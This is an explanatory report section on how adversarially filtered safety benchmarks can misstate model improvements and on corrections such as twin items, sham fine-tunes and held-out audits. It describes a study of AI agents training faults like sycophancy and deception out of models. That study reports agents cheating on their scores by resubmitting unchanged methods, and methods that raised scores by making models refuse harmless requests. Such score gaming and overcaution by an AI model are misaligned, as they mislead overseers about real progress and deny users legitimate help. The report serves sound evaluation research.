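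Large changes to a model can also lower its score. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after training on human preferences, the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly during the first stage, in which the model imitates sample answers. Evans and colleagues later reported the opposite for newer models, with chat models scoring well above raw models with similar knowledge. Preference training changes a model a great deal in both cases, so the amount of change cannot explain why one group's scores fell and the other's rose. Even the reference model can lose points if it changes in the wrong direction, as GPT-3 did on TruthfulQA when Lin and colleagues had it imitate a conspiracy theorist.

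When a model starts with a perfect score, any change in its score must be for the worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers in 1,300 responses to 26 questions about values and everyday decisions. After further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, about 5% of its answers were misaligned when its instructions included the model's default statement of its identity, and about 2% when they did not. The rise from zero is weak evidence that this training was unusually harmful, because the rate could not have fallen. The gap between 5% and 2% is better evidence that the identity statement mattered, because either figure could have been the higher one.

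Departing from the reference model raises a model's score when the departure runs against the reference model's usual mistakes and the benchmark leaves out the cases where that does harm. GPT-3 usually failed TruthfulQA by affirming myths, so a model that habitually denies claims or doesn't answer raises its score there. Models fail jailbreak tests by complying, so refusing raises their scores. The same habits help little on SimpleQA, whose questions require specific facts.

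The third claim, that a filtered score mostly measures divergence, is therefore too broad for most safety benchmarks. Random changes seem to produce modest, unreliable gains, at least for models other than the reference model. Changes in the direction a benchmark rewards can earn nearly full marks, and ordinary safety training often pushes models in that direction, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained only on jailbreaks. So a developer can end up with a model that refuses or disagrees too much without deliberately exploiting the benchmark.

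## How can a benchmark or a reported gain be corrected?

Some corrections depend on items or records that builders usually throw away, so builders can make them only while still choosing items. Others need only the finished benchmark and access to the models. Each fixes part of the problem, and a few make another part worse.

### Writing items without a target model

Builders can avoid filtering by writing items without trying them on a model. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard that the data company retired in January 2025, came close to this. Ten full-time red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) produced 1,000 prompts designed to draw harmful responses from a model. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without aiming at any particular model. A colleague who had written none of the prompts and had seen no model's responses then removed duplicates and clearly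 poor prompts. The red teamers first practiced on three models that were not on the leaderboard, and Scale AI left those 212 practice prompts out of the test.

Particular models may still have influenced the prompts. Outside the project, the red teamers practiced mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledges that the red teamers may have learned these models' weaknesses, but also that the models' training data may have included earlier attacks, which would help the models. The remaining 8.5% also matters because it amounts to about 85 prompts, more than any model on the leaderboard failed.

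The main drawback is that good models rarely fail such a test. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first of eight models, with 8 seriously harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4o came last with 67. The top six had between 8 and 20, with margins of error of 8 to 11, so the results hardly distinguished them. Halving those margins would take about four times as many prompts, and two people had to rate every response. Writing items this way also doesn't change which behavior the scoring rewards. Almost all the prompts were attacks, so a model that refused everything would have come first.

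### Filtering with models that stay out of the ranking

Benchmark builders who need hard items can filter with several unrelated models and leave those models out of the ranking, as Google did with five open-weight models for its test of recalled facts. Li describes a stricter version by Zheng and Yang, who chose items using the models of half the developers and scored only the models of the other half. No scored model then helped choose the items, but a related model may have, because developers build on each other's models. For example, a company's fine-tuned copy of Llama could be ranked on items that Meta's original helped select.

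Li calls it an open question how much such relatives carry over. In Li's measurements, enlarging the panel did not reduce the part of the penalty that came from relatives' votes. Spreading the panel across more model families helped the family that had dominated the panel, but Li did not test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate.

This remedy removes some of the builders' most interesting results. Filtering out easy items takes a fairly strong model, because a weak one leaves in many items that every strong model can answer, and the strongest models are the ones readers want to compare.

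Using more models does not remove ambiguous items either. A question on which careful people disagree can remain after filtering with any number of models, and items with wrong answer keys make up an even larger share of those left, as in the earlier calculation. Builders therefore need people to check the remaining items, preferably people who have not seen the official answers.

Li also recommends some record-keeping that takes very little effort. A release should name the panel's members and their families, state the rule and how it handles ties, and keep each member's result on every item. A ranking should list panel members and their relatives separately. It should also indicate whether the scored answers are the same ones used as votes, because the direction of the penalty is certain only when they are.

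### Testing the reference model again

Some of the reference model's failures were bad luck, so builders should run it again on the selected items and publish the new score. If the reference model gets 9% on the second run and a changed version gets 12%, the gain left to explain is 3 points, not the 12 measured from the reference model's original score of zero. This takes one extra run, or several if the benchmark is small.

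Builders should use the fresh answers only for scoring. If they also use them to discard the items that the model now passes, they have selected items a second time, and the model's score is zero again. Jeong narrowed a set of biomedical questions this way, and many borderline verdicts still changed in the next run.

Retesting does nothing about the mistakes a model makes every time.

### Keeping some of the removed items

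To measure losses, builders can publish a random share of the items that the filter removed. Anyone can then estimate the change over the whole candidate pool by giving each part its original weight. If the filter removed a share *W* of the pool, Li's formula for comparing two models is

change on the pool = (1 − *W*) × change on kept items + *W* × change on removed items

The example of 1,000 questions about misconceptions can serve again. The filter removed the 700 questions that the base model answered correctly and kept the other 300. Suppose the builders also publish a random 100 of the 700, and the changed model gets 40 of the 300 kept questions right and 9 of the 100 sampled ones wrong. The estimate is

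0.3 × 13.3 − 0.7 × 9.0 = 4.0 − 6.3 = −2.3 points

The sampling error is about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% range from −5.9 to +1.3. The range is too wide to show that the model got worse, but it rules out a gain close to the published 13 points. Publishing 400 of the removed questions would cut the error to about 0.6 points, which is enough to establish the decline.

Readers who have only the kept items can work out how large the hidden losses must be to reverse a reported gain. Li divides the reported difference by the share of items removed, here 13.3/0.7, or 19 points. The overall result reverses if the changed model's gain over the base model is more than 19 points lower on the removed items than on the kept ones. In this example, that happens when the model loses more than 5.7% of the removed questions.

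*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a set of tests of moral judgement, offers a precedent. Two small language models, trained repeatedly on part of the data, scored the remaining items. The items with the highest average error became a separate hard test set. A sample of the other items became the normal test set, after a further check that people agreed on the answers. A model's scores on the two sets let a reader see whether it improved only on the hard items. The reader would also need to know how many items each set represents to combine the scores into one estimate, and the extra check means that the normal set is not a purely random sample.

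Weighting back is much less precise when failures are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 dangerous requests, the new version fixed 50 of the old version's 100 failures but failed on 60 of the 9,900 requests the old version had handled safely. A random sample of 1,000 of those requests would contain about six of the new failures, each representing about ten. The estimated net change would be 10 more failures, with an error of about 23 in either direction. Even a sample of 5,000 would leave an error of about 8.

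For this reason, builders of safety tests should keep all the removed items if they can. The items already have answer keys or scoring rules because the filter used them, so the extra work is mostly running and grading the models. A stronger reference model also tends to remove more items, as Phang and colleagues saw on both of their tests of everyday common sense, so more of the final estimate depends on the removed items.

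Giving each part its original weight also returns wrong answer keys to their original share of the pool. But it cannot balance a pool that contains only harmful requests, and in adversarial collection the original pool is often unavailable because nobody saved the failed attempts.

### Pairing each item with its opposite

A twin is a second item that looks like the first but has the opposite right answer. For example, a true claim can be the twin of a false one, and a harmless role-play request can be the twin of a jailbreak. The builders must include each twin whether or not the reference model gets it right. If they keep only the twins it gets wrong, the benchmark will again leave out items that the reference model gets right and another model could get wrong.

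In the sycophancy example from the previous section, the reference model accepted 95% of true claims. If each false claim it wrongly accepted has a true twin, it should get about 95% of the twins right.

| Changed model | False claims the reference model accepted | True twins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Rejects every claim | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Changes 30% of its answers at random | 30% | 68% | 49% |
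| Corrects half of its mistakes, with no new ones | 50% | 97.5% | 73.8% |

Rejecting everything or answering more randomly now barely raises the average score, while a real improvement still produces a visible gain. In general, random departure at rate *d* raises the average by *d*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of twins that the reference model got right. The correction is therefore weaker if the reference model also does badly on the twins.

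Some builders might prefer to give credit only when a model gets both halves of a pair right. A model that always accepts or always rejects would then score zero. But this rule restores some of the reward for random departure, because the reference model again scores zero, while a model that randomly changes 30% of the reference model's answers would get both halves right in about 20% of pairs.

Adding twins roughly doubles the work of writing items, and a good twin can be hard to write. If a twin is much easier than the original item, or differs in length or tone, a model can learn to tell the two apart by style. Some harmful requests have no harmless version that resembles them. Twins also don't remove the reference model's disadvantage. It gets none of the original items right, because they were built from its mistakes, while an unrelated model will get some of them right.

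### Checking a gain on an existing benchmark

Someone who did not build a benchmark can still count losses as well as gains. If the full pool of questions exists, the clearest report gives both numbers, such as 40 gained and 60 lost. If it does not, a related set of unfiltered questions may work instead, such as the original MMLU for MMLU-Pro or the 380 TruthfulQA questions that Lin and colleagues did not test on GPT-3. Li advises researchers to save each model's result on every item and to report changes in score separately from changes in ranking.

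A researcher can also check how much of the gain would have come from any training of the same size by training a sham fine-tune, a control model given the same amount of training on data with the intended lesson removed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used one in an experiment on sycophancy. The experiment trained models with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two responses to a prompt and trains it to make the preferred one more likely. In each of the 1,000 training pairs, a user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct.

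Pandey's training pairs included equal numbers of right and wrong user proposals. The preferred response agreed when the user was right, and disagreed and gave the right answer when the user was wrong. If every user had been wrong, the model could have satisfied every pair by always disagreeing, which is the over-correction that many one-sided tests reward. With both kinds of proposal, its response had to depend on whether the proposal was true.

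For the sham, Pandey kept the same prompts and drew responses from the same pool, but chose the preferred response in each pair at random. The sham model was therefore trained on the same kind of text for the same number of updates, but with no consistent preference to learn.

On 50 questions held back from training, the real training cut sycophantic answers from 28% to 2% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% for Gemma-2-2B. With so few questions, these percentages are rough. Pandey used the sham to study the models' internal activity. A simple classifier had learned from that activity to recognise when a user was wrong. Pandey measured how well it also recognised false statements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real training changed this score by at most 0.026 and sham training by at most 0.002. Pandey concludes that the training changed the models' behaviour but left their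 internal signal of falsehood in place.

To test a benchmark gain, one would score the sham model on the benchmark itself. Equal training does not quite make the comparison fair, because random preferences pull a model in conflicting directions and may leave it almost unchanged. The tiny effect of Pandey's sham on the classifier is consistent with this. Such a sham will gain little even on a benchmark that rewards every departure from the base model.

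The sham should therefore have the same departure rate as the real fine-tune. A researcher can train it longer or more strongly until it changes as many answers. The researcher should measure both rates on the full pool or a neutral set of questions, not on the filtered benchmark. On filtered yes-or-no items, the departure rate is the score, so matching the rates there would force the two models' scores to be equal.

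If the real fine-tune then scores 40% and several shams average 15%, random departure does not explain about 25 points of the score. Several shams are necessary because a single one can score high or low by chance. Gupta and colleagues trained control models on harmless prompts, and those models' scores moved in different directions on different safety tests. Even a good set of shams cannot reveal a model that always disagrees, because such a model departs in the direction the benchmark rewards. Detecting it requires true proposals, harmless requests or other twins.

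### When the same items guide the tuning

Developers often try many versions of a model or prompt and report the one with the best score. Some of that version's lead is luck, so its score tends to fall on new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 30% and a developer tests each on a different set of 500 questions. The best will score about 34.6% on average. If all 50 are tested on the same questions, as they usually are, the excess over 30% is smaller because their scores are correlated.

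Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called SIREN in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates, then take questions that the search never used and split them randomly in half. Scores on one half determine each candidate's weight, and the other half supplies the weighted result. They average the results over ten such splits. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly reweight the questions 2,000 times, taking into account that a question can affect both the choice of candidate and its score.

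The weights are gradual because picking a single winner is unstable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when a single winner was picked from nearly tied candidates, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with gradual weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using eleven open models and two ways of searching for prompts. The winning prompt's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. For random search on mathematics, SIREN gave the correct answer on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 21 when using the winning prompt's score.

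These comparisons favor SIREN because the reference value uses the same gradual weighting. At the chosen setting, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who deploys the best candidate would expect to do better than that. Another method tested in the paper gives a fairer measure of the winner's curse. It picks a single winner on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over repeated splits. Its average was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the whole pool. Part of this gap arises because half the questions identify the best candidate less reliably than the full set does.

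SIREN needs a second pool of questions and many more model runs. It also does not correct for adversarial filtering, because if the reference model failed every question in the pool, both halves of each split have the same bias.

### A test of several safeguards together

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment that combined many of these safeguards. The study also appeared under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen took part through Anthropic's fellows programme, Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. In the experiment, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, yielding to jailbreaks and inventing facts.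 Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

The choice of models looks at first like the problem this report describes. For each fault, Chen and colleagues considered only models that scored between 5% and 90% on every relevant benchmark, and picked the one with the most room to improve. The score was then the share of that room that a method closed:

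share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. In the earlier notation, with *a* for the base model's accuracy, *g* for its gain rate and *l* for its loss rate, the share of the gap closed equals *g* − *al*/(1 − *a*). On a benchmark made only of the model's own mistakes, the score would be just *g*. Chen and colleagues picked a weak model but kept all the items, including the ones it got right, so losses still counted against a method.

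When researchers pick a weak model, the results are evidence of how well the methods work on models that clearly have the fault, but are less informative about an average model. Some of the chosen model's weakness may also be bad luck with the particular questions, although this cannot inflate a comparison that uses the same questions before and after training.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method was measured by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each one, and the agents' target was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that achieved 80%, 50% and 10% on three benchmarks would score 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. The score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward.

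When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains usually did not carry over to others. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave three teams of eight agents a different benchmark each to improve. The typical agent's best method achieved 69%, 24% and 79% of the possible improvement on its own team's benchmark in the three teams respectively. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the three benchmarks the team had not seen by at most 3 points in either direction.

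A similar trial dealt with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of a model. The winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on the benchmark it was optimised for and 69% on the benchmark used as the hidden test. On two others it achieved 2% and −12%, so performance on one of them got worse. Testing on the hidden benchmark alone would have missed the method's failure on two of the four benchmarks.

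In the main experiment, the agents never saw the hidden benchmark, and their instructions did not name it. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

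Some hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. The hidden power-seeking test, for example, used different games from the same collection. A hidden test can also reward the same shift in behavior as the visible ones. The hidden jailbreak test, like the visible one, consisted of harmful requests, so a model that refused too much would do well on both.

### Audits and the best of many attempts

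The most independent check was an open-ended audit, because Chen and colleagues did not use its results to choose anything. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so it was no longer a fully independent test of those methods. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked with the trained model for up to five turns and graded the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every combination of fault and conversation length.

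They also audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two of the faults, with 100 conversations each.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

All the ranked methods had improved on every visible benchmark. Yet for deception, the lowest-ranked method made the audited model significantly worse than no training did. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of greater safety. Most of the benefit came from moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, and the top method was little or no better than a middling one. The agents may have reached the limit of what these small models can learn, or of what the benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per fault are too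 few to distinguish such a limit from slow but steady improvement.

The researchers acknowledge that the winning score suffers from the winner's curse, because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The audit and the hidden benchmark protect against such luck better than the visible scores do, because a run that is lucky on one set of questions will not usually be lucky on another.

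### What the capability check let through

A model can score as safer by becoming less capable, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged one of three general abilities. They tested knowledge with 300 questions from MMLU, arithmetic with 200 problems from GSM8K, and instruction following with 200 prompts from IFEval. A method failed only if the 95% range around its score lay entirely below the range for the untrained model.

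This rule is lenient. With 200 prompts and an accuracy of 70%, each range extends about 6 points either side of the score, so the two ranges stop overlapping only after a fall of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that passing the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Instruction following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and arithmetic fell by 10 points for the method designed to counter reward exploitation. All of these methods passed. The abstract of the version with the bolder title describes general capability as preserved, while the other version's abstract describes it as "largely" preserved.

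Counting gains and losses on the same prompts would have made the check more sensitive without any extra testing. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, a trained model gets 30 wrong that it got right before training, and 10 right that it got wrong before. Its score falls by 10 points, which the rule allows. But if training had no real effect on ability, a split this uneven among the 40 changed answers would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

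In the trials that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. Without this rule, the agents would have got the highest scores by teaching the model to refuse. The rejected methods achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 95% on another, compared with 29% and 43% for the accepted methods. The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum for acceptance was 58%.

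They applied similar rules when they had agents work on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. One rule rejected models whose replies had degenerated into fragments or repetition, because an auditor would find nothing harmful in such replies. Other rules covered needless refusals, awareness of being tested and any significant decline on one of the ten behaviours. For the smaller model, the best accepted version scored 21.6, while a version rejected for refusing too much scored 48.0. Needless refusals contributed to 69 of 73 rejections for that model and 84 of 90 for the larger one. The agents were optimising the audit score itself in these runs, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

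The study's main comparisons are with untrained models, not sham fine-tunes, but its single-benchmark trials come close to a sham comparison. The winning jailbreak methods changed the models enough to produce large gains on one test, but their average change on three other tests was near zero. For sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning on public data tried at least 150 methods, and the best achieved 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 26% when agents could use any method. On benchmarks that nobody had filtered against the model under test, changing the model was not enough to raise its score by much.
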